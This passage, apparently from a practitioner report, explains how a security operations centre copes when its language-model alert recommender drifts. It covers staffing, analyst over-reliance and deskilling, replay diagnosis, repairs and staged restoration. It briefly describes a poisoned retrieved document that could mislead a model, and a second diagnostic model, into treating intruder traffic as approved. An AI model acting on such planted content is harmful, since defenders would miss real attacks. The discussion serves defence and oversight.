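The same analysts are needed to review new alerts and to recheck those the recommender closed before it was withdrawn. Suppose recall fell to 80% a week before the withdrawal, and the recommender closed 11,200 alerts during that week, including 28 attacks. At 50 reviews a shift, analysts would need 224 shifts to recheck them all.

If the SOC knows that the model was missing session-token thefts, it can reopen only the 1,134 closures of that type, which takes about 23 shifts. About 2.5% of them are attacks, which is close to the share in the 500 highest-ranked new alerts (14 attacks, or 2.8%) and about six times the share in the 1,500 new alerts that nobody reads. The SOC should therefore review many of the old closures before lower-ranked new alerts. It should start with the newest closures and the most valuable machines, since a review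 can usually prevent less damage once an attack has run for a week.

When the SOC doesn't know which attacks the model missed, it could start by reviewing cases that were closed after a search failed or returned nothing. Tsegai and colleagues linked such closures to missed attacks.

The security team can also skip some closed alerts, because an attack may still have another alert in the queue, as in Canale's simulated SOC. If an analyst has already investigated a related alert on the same machine, the closed one can probably wait.

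### Finding enough people

At 50 reviews per shift, an analyst spends just under ten minutes on each alert. The invented SOC needs 40 shifts a day to read all 2,000 alerts and 10 to read 500. If everyone works five days a week, 10 daily shifts require 14 employees and 40 require 56, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Calling in all 14 employees on their days off adds only four shifts a day.

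The table compares the options. It assumes that the six attacks outside the top 500 are spread evenly among the other 1,500 alerts, and that analysts recognise every attack they read.

| Option | Alerts read per day | Attacks found, of 20 | Main drawback |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ten shifts, accepted delay | 500 | 14 | 1,500 more unread alerts every day |
| Ten shifts, one noisy rule off | 500 | 14.4 | Loses any attack that only this rule detects |
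| All 14 employees every day | 700 | 14.8 | Lasts a few days at most |
| Ten shifts plus 20 from an outside provider | 1,500 | 18 | Needs access and a contract beforehand |
| Forty shifts | 2,000 | 20 | Needs 56 employees |

At the earlier invented price of $15 a review, 20 outside shifts cost $15,000 and find four more attacks, which would otherwise cost $80,000. The provider would be worth hiring even at several times that rate. However, its analysts won't know which activity is normal in the organisation, so they may miss more attacks. The SOC should also ask whether the provider uses the same language model, because the provider could then have the same problem.

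Switching off a noisy rule helps only if its alerts rank high enough for analysts to read. The table assumes that the rule produces 100 of the top 500 alerts and detects no attacks, so analysts can read 100 others instead. Security engineers interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* described writing detection rules as slow work that needs careful tuning, so it is poorly suited to the first day without the model.

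When a SOC accepts delay, the delayed alerts usually never get read. With 100 spare reviews a day, it would need 45 days to clear the backlog from a three-day withdrawal of the model. It is more honest to let low-ranked alerts expire after a set time and keep the data searchable in case an attack comes to light. Many SOCs already work this way in practice. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams couldn't keep pace, and says that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations.

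### What practitioners fear

The arithmetic assumes that analysts work as well without the model as they did before it arrived, but security staff have doubts about this. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* is based on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. When asked to rate five risks of language models, they rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview, mainly because an analyst who trusts a wrong answer can let a real attack through.

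Participants engaged little with drift and generally thought it manageable. Almost all of them linked it to changing attacks, and one security chief doubted that attacks had changed much in five to ten years. If participants were thinking mainly of new attacks, they may have overlooked provider changes and outdated local information. Drift also does more harm when analysts have stopped checking the model's recommendations.

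The study groups the participants' explanations for over-reliance into seven human factors:

- Lack of expertise: analysts who know less about a subject trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do.
- Familiarisation: constant use makes people less able to check independently.
- Normalisation: as trust grows, people gradually stop questioning the output.
- Time pressure: a busy analyst accepts the answer as a shortcut.
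- Burnout and fatigue: tired people have less energy for critical evaluation.
- Presentation bias: the model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer.
- Identification: analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI system.

One SOC manager described how staff could skip a review because the tool usually works, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing the change. An analyst feared that SOCs would produce a generation of staff who can't function without models.

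Participants often recommended safeguards they didn't use. Nearly all brought up retrieval as a way to reduce errors, but only one reported using it. Several proposed training a model on their own data, but none had. They recommended running models on their own machines, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their SOC. Human review was more common in practice, although a few admitted they didn't always check the output. To counter over-reliance, participants suggested awareness training and automated validation, but the study's list of countermeasures doesn't include practicing without the model.

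The researchers recorded participants' perceptions and didn't measure how well anyone worked. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, and the researchers chose the five risks. German public research funds and the company nicos AG supported the study.

### Speed, accuracy and wrong advice

Most experiments on security analysts measure how well they work with AI, which is weak evidence of whether they have lost skill. Microsoft's trial of its own Phishing Triage Agent is useful because it also tested wrong advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly divided 167 outside analysts into three groups. Each analyst sorted 25 reported emails, five of them malicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The third saw the emails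 in the same order but didn't know that an AI system had chosen it.

Analysts with the agent could find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, provided the agent made no mistakes and they read only the emails it flagged. About 83% of that gain came from skipping the unflagged emails. When analysts read the whole queue, they averaged 50.5 seconds per email with the agent and 56.9 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gain would therefore disappear once analysts had to read every email, even if their own skill hadn't changed.

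Analysts found 79% of the malicious emails without AI and would have found 88% with a perfect agent. With an agent of 80% precision and recall, the figure was 70%, but Bono found that the difference from the result without AI wasn't statistically significant.

To test wrong advice, Bono gave each analyst one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible explanation. Of the analysts who saw the verdict, 46% missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working without AI. A false "malicious" verdict had no clear effect; 54% accepted it, and 48% made the same mistake unaided. Bono told participants that the agent's benign verdicts were about 95% correct, so their trust was partly reasonable.

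Bono concludes that having analysts re-read emails the agent has judged harmless has little benefit, because they tend to agree with the agent. This tendency is also a good reason to hide the model's old verdicts when a SOC reopens closed cases. Reviewers who don't know the verdict may do about as well as the group without AI.

Other security studies report gains in speed and accuracy, but vendors were closely involved in them. Ndichu and colleagues describe an earlier Microsoft trial of Security Copilot with 149 novices, who were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate with the tool. They note that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that the trial was neither blinded nor peer-reviewed.

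The Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* describes a test with the vendor Dropzone AI, in which analysts investigated two alerts with or without its platform. Analysts who used the platform were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate, according to CIO Influence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* reports that AI support helped analysts keep writing detailed reports when they would normally start to include less detail. If the SOC works without the model for a long time, it may therefore need shorter shifts or simpler report forms.

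An accurate tool doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, cites a study of a security tool that explained its AI output. Analysts barely used it, and it didn't improve their accuracy.

Medical research also shows that wrong advice can lead experts to change a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

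The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. A SOC that keeps the model in approval mode should therefore make rejecting an action as quick as approving it.

### Measured loss of skill

Nobody seems to have measured security analysts' skills before and after long use of AI. The nearest evidence is from programming, where *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help weren't significantly faster, and they ended up weaker at reading code, debugging and understanding concepts, especially if they used it passively. This suggests that beginners who use AI may fail to learn a skill, which is different from experts losing one.

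Medical studies have tested experts directly, with conflicting results. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced such a tool with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The European Commission and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science funded the study.

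The study compared earlier patients with later ones, without randomisation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections: the two groups of patients differed, the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and other measures of detection didn't fall significantly. The differences between patients probably don't explain the whole decline. The later group was slightly younger, which would tend to lower detection, but it also had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and the decline remained after adjustment for age and sex. Seasonal changes or other trends could still have contributed, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

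A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
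|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final result differed significantly from its first. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the tool, but after adjusting for differences between patients, almost none of that improvement remained once they no longer had it. Their good results with AI therefore didn't show that they had learned to work better alone.

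The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six-point fall in the Polish study. It also used a different AI tool and a different measure, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Skill loss after a few months of AI assistance is plausible but unproven, and a SOC would have to test its own analysts to find out whether it affects them.

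### A drill without the model

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes testing for skill loss by measuring people's expertise before an organisation introduces a tool, then regularly removing the tool and checking whether they can find known errors. Real outages are a poor substitute for these tests, because the difficult cases or system changes that cause an outage can also make people perform worse.

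In the hypothetical SOC, each of the 14 analysts could work one shift a quarter without the model. The analyst receives the original logs and 50 alerts ranked by fixed rules, including six planted attacks. The recommender processes the same alerts in the background, and a colleague checks any alert that the analyst closed but the recommender would have escalated. These shifts account for 700 reviews a quarter, under 2% of the SOC's total.

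The SOC should record three results:

- Attacks found, as a share of those planted, with each type of attack counted separately.
- Delay, from the moment an alert arrives to the analyst's decision.
- Backlog, meaning the number of alerts unread at the end of the shift, and how many of them concern valuable machines.

With 84 planted attacks a quarter, the SOC has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share found from 80% to 60% between one quarter and the next. It has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall to 70%, so it should also compare longer periods. Six attacks are too few to judge one person, because an analyst who normally finds 80% would find three or fewer about 10% of the time. The drill may also overstate how many attacks analysts find in real work, where attacks are much rarer, because people who know they are taking part may look harder.

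Nobody has established how often analysts need to practice without the model. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* includes among the things still to measure how people's detection skills change over the long term and what effect a required reserve of practice has. Quarterly shifts without the model are a reasonable start, and the SOC can add more if results fall. Analysts who joined after the model arrived may never have worked without it, so they could do a monthly shift in their first year. Senior analysts should take part too, since the doctors in the Polish study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

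Individual shifts don't test whether the whole SOC can withdraw the recommender, so the team could practise this twice a year with its night staff, on-call reserves and outside provider. A full day on live alerts would cost $100,000 (an invented figure), because the SOC would find 14 attacks without the recommender instead of the 19 it would find with the recommender at its normal 95% recall. The team can instead do the first hour live, at a cost of about $4,000, and then work through a recorded day with known answers.

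The drill results should also change the SOC's rule for withdrawing the model, because the earlier 70% limit was based on analysts recognising every attack they read. Suppose the drills show that analysts recognise 75% on their own and 90% with the model's summaries. Working alone, they would find 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 attacks a day, while with a recommender of recall r they would find 20 × r × 0.90. These totals are equal when r is about 58%, so the SOC should keep a drifting model until its recall falls below that. If practice raised the analysts' unaided recognition rate to 90%, the limit would return to 70%.

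## Finding the cause, repairing the system and restoring it

While people handle the alerts, the SOC can investigate why the recommender got worse. The main method is replay, in which the SOC runs saved cases through old and new versions of the system, changing one part at a time. Without replay, the team may repair the wrong part, for example by going back to an older model when the real problem is an outdated asset list.

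### A two-by-two replay

Suppose the provider updated the model in the same month that attackers changed their methods. The SOC takes one group of attacks from before that month and one from after, and runs both groups through the old and new models. It keeps the prompt, documents and thresholds the same. The table gives the recall in this invented example.

| | Old cases | New cases |
|---|---:|---:|
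| Old model | 95% | 88% |
| New model | 92% | 80% |

Recall has fallen by 15 points, from 95% to 80%. The new cases cost the old model 7 points, and the new model costs 3 points on the old cases. Those two losses add up to 10, so the combination costs another 5:

(95 − 80) − (95 − 88) − (95 − 92) = 5

Going back to the old model would raise recall by 8 points, because it catches 88% of the new attacks the SOC now faces, while the new model catches 80%. Recall would still be 7 points below its original level, and the SOC would need a different repair to recover the rest.

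The extra 5 points don't prove that the new model is especially weak against new attacks. The old model's miss rate is 2.4 times as high on new cases as on old ones (12% versus 5%), and the new model's miss rate on old cases is 1.6 times the old model's (8% versus 5%). Multiplying these effects gives 5% × 2.4 × 1.6 = 19.2%, almost the 20% observed. The extra loss could also be chance. With 200 attacks in each group, and treating the four results as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 14 points. The SOC would need about 600 attacks in each group to exclude zero.

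The SOC should also compare the two models case by case. If the old model gets 95 of 100 old cases right and the new model gets 92, the new model must have failed between three and eight cases that the old model got right, because it can have fixed at most five. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these new failures negative flips. They studied five updates to small open-weight models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the older models had solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those.

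### Replaying more than two parts

If the model, prompt, documents and thresholds have all changed, there are 16 possible combinations of old and new parts. The SOC can learn most of what it needs by testing ten: the complete old system, the complete new system, the four versions of the old system with one part updated, and the four versions of the new system with one part reverted. The last four are more useful for choosing a repair because they measure what reverting each part would achieve now.

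The retrieval experiment by Borah and colleagues shows why it helps to make changes one at a time. Their improved search scored 15 points higher than plain retrieval. Keyword search added 5 of those points, and a rule favouring exact vulnerability numbers added the other 10. A team that introduced both at once might have credited keyword search with most of the gain.

Each configuration needs several runs. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected a silent change by the provider, but they ran each prompt only three to five times and acknowledge that ordinary randomness can look the same as a change in the model, its safety policies or its serving system.

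Rerunning the old model on the old cases can help narrow down the cause. If a pinned version that once scored 95% now scores 88% on the same cases, with the same prompt and documents, the provider has probably changed its safeguards or serving software, in which case returning to that version wouldn't fix the problem.

If the SOC suspects tampering, it should run the replay on an isolated copy that can't act on real systems. It should also be careful about using another language model to investigate, because a second model that reads the same poisoned document might also conclude that the intruder's traffic is approved. El Hamraoui and colleagues' design requirements include preventing whatever misled an agent from influencing the tool that diagnoses it.

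### When the old model no longer exists

If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the SOC can't test it on new cases. The SOC still has the old model's saved score of 95% on old cases, and it can run the new model on both old and new cases. It would find that the new model scores 3 points lower than the old one on old cases, and that the new model's recall is 12 points lower on new cases than on old ones. It couldn't tell how many of those 12 points the old model would also have lost.

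An open-weight model on the SOC's own machines can serve as a control, because no provider can change it. If the control's recall falls from 90% to 83% on the new cases, the new attacks are probably harder for models in general. This is only rough evidence, since the control and the old model may have different weaknesses. If the new attacks began before the update, the SOC's logs may also contain the old model's recommendations on some of them.

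### Repairs and their side effects

| Repair | What it can fix | What it can break | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a pinned version | Losses from a model update | Detection of attacks that only the newer model catches | Run both models on old and new cases |
| Refresh retrieved documents | Outdated advisories and local facts | Searches that used to find the right document | Use cases that need new documents and cases that need old ones |
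| Correct the prompt | Missing, outdated or contradictory instructions | Other tasks, output format and calibration | Run the whole reference set several times |
| Reset thresholds | Confidence scores that have moved up or down | The length of the queue, or recall for one alert type | Use recent attacks and a realistic share of harmless alerts |
| Retrain a small classifier | Misses on new attacks with enough checked examples | Results on older attacks and harmless look-alikes | Use attacks later than the training data, older attacks and benign twins |
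| Change provider | Refusals, a retired model or one model's weaknesses | Prompts, formats, thresholds and contract terms | Test everything, as for a new system |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, prompt, retrieval ranking or main documents change. The organisation then accepts or rolls back the change. The new answers may be worded differently, but they must not introduce factual errors, weaker refusals or other breaches. A SOC can use its reference set this way to test repairs as well as provider changes.

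#### Going back to an older model

A SOC that returns to a pinned version loses whatever the newer one did better. It could try to avoid this by sending only some cases to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested this approach: they ranked requests by their risk of a negative flip and sent the riskiest 10% to the old model. In the three examples they describe, the better of two ranking signals caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips. Only one example had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of HumanEval's 164 problems. In the others, the new model had answered many of the redirected requests correctly, and the old model got some of these wrong.

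Negative flips are also hard to predict on live cases. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence identified them with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 when the analysis was limited to questions the old model was known to have answered correctly. A SOC wouldn't have that information for a new alert, and without it the AUC was 0.59 to 0.63. Most of the other signals require access to the model's internal calculations, which hosted models rarely provide.

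The SOC could instead run both models on every alert and escalate it if either model recommends escalation. Recall on the new cases would be at least 88%, but there would be more false alarms. If each model escalates 19% of harmless alerts and they often disagree, the combined rate could easily exceed the 24% that the invented SOC's staff can review.

#### Documents, prompts and thresholds

When a document is out of date, the SOC should add the new version to the live index and remove the old one, because the search may otherwise keep finding it. A copy of the old version should stay in the archive for replays. The SOC should also remove a poisoned document from the live index and keep a copy in the archive. If it only goes back to an older model, the document stays in the index and can mislead that model too.

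Correcting a prompt for one type of alert can affect how the recommender handles others. Anthropic found a similar side effect when an instruction to write shorter answers made Claude Code worse at programming. The SOC should recheck its thresholds after each correction.

Resetting a threshold is quick, but it only helps with attacks that score near the cut-off. In the invented SOC, a reset that sent analysts the 100 closures with the lowest confidence would reveal only about one more attack a day. No reasonable threshold would catch an attack that the model labels harmless with high confidence, like many of the path traversal requests that ModernBERT scored as ordinary traffic.

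#### Retraining a classifier

Few SOCs can retrain a hosted language model, but some use a small classifier for part of their triage. Freitas and colleagues report that Microsoft retrained its Guided Response classifiers weekly on incidents that customers' analysts had graded. This avoids training the classifiers on their own closures, although the analysts may have seen the classifiers' recommendations before grading.

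The training history covered between 7 and 180 days, depending on the region, because processing more incidents required too much memory. A classifier trained on only a week of history could stop recognizing an attack that hadn't appeared for a month. Microsoft also grouped together all detection rules with fewer than ten alerts, so the classifier would at first have learned very little from a new rule.

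Microsoft's tolerance for small dips between versions is sensible when the data changes every week, but the losses can add up. If a SOC compares each version only with the previous one and accepts a one-point drop in recall each week, it could lose ten points in ten weeks. It should also compare each version with a fixed older one.

Retraining can cause unrelated mistakes too. *ReCatcher* (2025) found that, in models that write Python code, the choice of data for further training could introduce syntax errors, and that merging a model with its original base model could make it worse overall. These results are about programming, so they're only an analogy for triage. The better evidence for triage is that ModernBERT tended to escalate benign twins after retraining on scanner exploits.

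#### Changing provider

A new model may be better at security but still break the software that reads its output. Chishti and colleagues gave seven Claude models 25 programming prompts and found that results varied most for structured data. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task required Python. If a SOC's software expects the single word "escalate" but receives it inside a longer structure, the software may not pass on the alert. The SOC should make sure a person gets any answer its software can't read.

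### Microsoft's email-filter rollback

In one documented case, Microsoft returned a security model to its previous version. From 25 April 2025, a machine-learning model that filters mail in Exchange Online marked legitimate Gmail messages as spam because they resembled messages used in spam attacks. Microsoft had restored the earlier model by 1 May. It then monitored the service before confirming that the problem was over, according to the incident text quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*.

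Other records support this account. The user janakkhadka (2025) reported the problem on Microsoft's forum in *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*. An outside expert replied on 1 May that, according to Microsoft's latest update, the change had been reverted. The user answered that the incident hadn't initially appeared on their organisation's service-health page. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (5 degradations at 2025-05-05 08:04)* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's status feed, lists the service as restored early on 2 May Japan time (still 1 May in UTC).

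In the meantime, customers could write rules to let Gmail messages through. Such a rule would also let through some malicious Gmail messages, so it should expire once the model is fixed. Going back to the old model may also have let through some spam that the newer one would have caught.

The filter is only partly comparable to a failing recommender. It wasn't described as a language model, and its mistakes were false alarms, which people notice when their mail disappears. If it had started letting attacks through, customers would have had less reason to complain, and the rollback might have taken much longer.

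Later incidents at Microsoft show that repairing a filter doesn't undo its earlier decisions. In September 2025, an anti-spam service wrongly flagged more than 6,000 web addresses. Microsoft's *MO1148487* (2025) describes a plan to unblock the addresses and then reprocess the affected messages. If Microsoft had reversed the order, the service could have blocked the same messages again.

In February 2026, an updated rule for web addresses quarantined legitimate emails for about a week. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that Microsoft had to fix a fault in its unblocking process before it could release them. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) reports that the incident ended on 12 February, after the company had released the last messages. After repairing its recommender, a SOC likewise has to correct wrong verdicts in its store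 of past cases and reopen risky closures. It should practise these steps, because the tools for them can fail too.

### Separate cases for repair and approval

Before developing a repair, the SOC must divide the new attacks into two groups, one for developing the repair and one for approving the recommender's return. It should keep all attacks from the same campaign in the same group and put the most recent attacks in the approval group. Once it has a repair, it should rerun the reference set with the new attacks added.

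If the team keeps adjusting the system until it passes the approval cases, a pass means little. Take the earlier return rule of at most 12 misses in 200 tests, which a recommender with 90% recall has a 3% chance of passing. If the team tries 20 versions, all with a true recall of 90%, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

Versions tested on the same cases usually make similar mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 3%. If a version fails and the team examines its mistakes to improve the next one, those cases should move to the repair group, and the team needs new cases for approval. Sheng and Lu acknowledge a similar limitation in their experiment. They chose the ranking signals after seeing the results, so a live system would need separate data to choose them.

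### Shadow running

During shadow running, analysts still decide what to do about every alert they read. The recommender processes the same alerts, but analysts don't see its output and it has no permission to act. This tests parts of the system that a replay can miss, such as live log searches and the current document index.

The SOC can also send planted tests to the recommender alone. Because no analyst has to review them, the SOC could run all 200 in a day if it has enough varied cases. Real attacks take longer to collect. If people find 14 a day, they reach 59 on the fifth day, and under the earlier sample-size rule, 59 without a miss would support a recall of at least 95%. Even a good recommender often misses at least one in 59, so it is more practical to base the pass mark on the 200 planted tests and check the real attacks for any type the recommender keeps missing.

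The attacks that people find are a biased sample. In the invented SOC, they find 14 of the 20 daily attacks, because fixed rules rank the other six too low for anyone to read. Over five days, 30 attacks would be missing from the comparison. The recommender may have trouble with the same ones, since both it and the rules may rely on obvious signs such as repeated failed sign-ins. Suppose it escalates 95% of the attacks people find and only half of those they miss. Measured recall would be 95%, but true recall would be

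(14 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.50) / 20 ≈ 82%

Analysts can find some of the missing attacks by reading the alerts that the recommender would have escalated, but this finds only attacks it caught, so adding them to the sample makes its recall look even better. A random sample of the 1,500 unread alerts is fairer but slow, since at 50 reviews a day analysts would find about one missing attack every five days. The SOC can get evidence faster by planting attacks of the types that its fixed rules rank low, and from incidents that customers or other teams report.

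### Restoring tasks before permissions

Each extra day without a repaired recommender costs the hypothetical SOC about $100,000 in missed attacks, so it makes sense to restore some of the recommender's work once the planted tests are done and wait longer before restoring its permission to act. If the SOC suspects tampering, it should restore nothing until it has removed the cause.

The recommender could return in four steps:

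1. Let it choose some of the alerts that nobody is reading. Analysts give up the 100 lowest-ranked of their 500 daily reviews and read the model's choices instead. If it chooses badly, the SOC loses only those reviews. It can also write summaries, which analysts see after recording their own verdict.
2. Let it close alerts again, starting with low-value machines and the alert types on which it did well. The SOC waits for the comparison with real attacks before adding the rest, and restarts its blind audits as soon as closures resume.
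3. Restore quick, reversible actions, such as ending a user's session. Before this step, the recommender has to meet the earlier five-day test for normal operation, and analysts should have checked its recommended actions on live cases.
4. Consider destructive actions last, if at all. For actions such as deleting a mailbox, the SOC may reasonably decide to keep human approval permanently.

If results get worse after any step, the SOC should withdraw what it has just restored and replay the new failures. Restoring one thing at a time makes the cause much easier to find. The team should also keep the last working configuration ready until the repaired one has handled live alerts for several weeks, and save the repaired system's results as the baseline for future tests.
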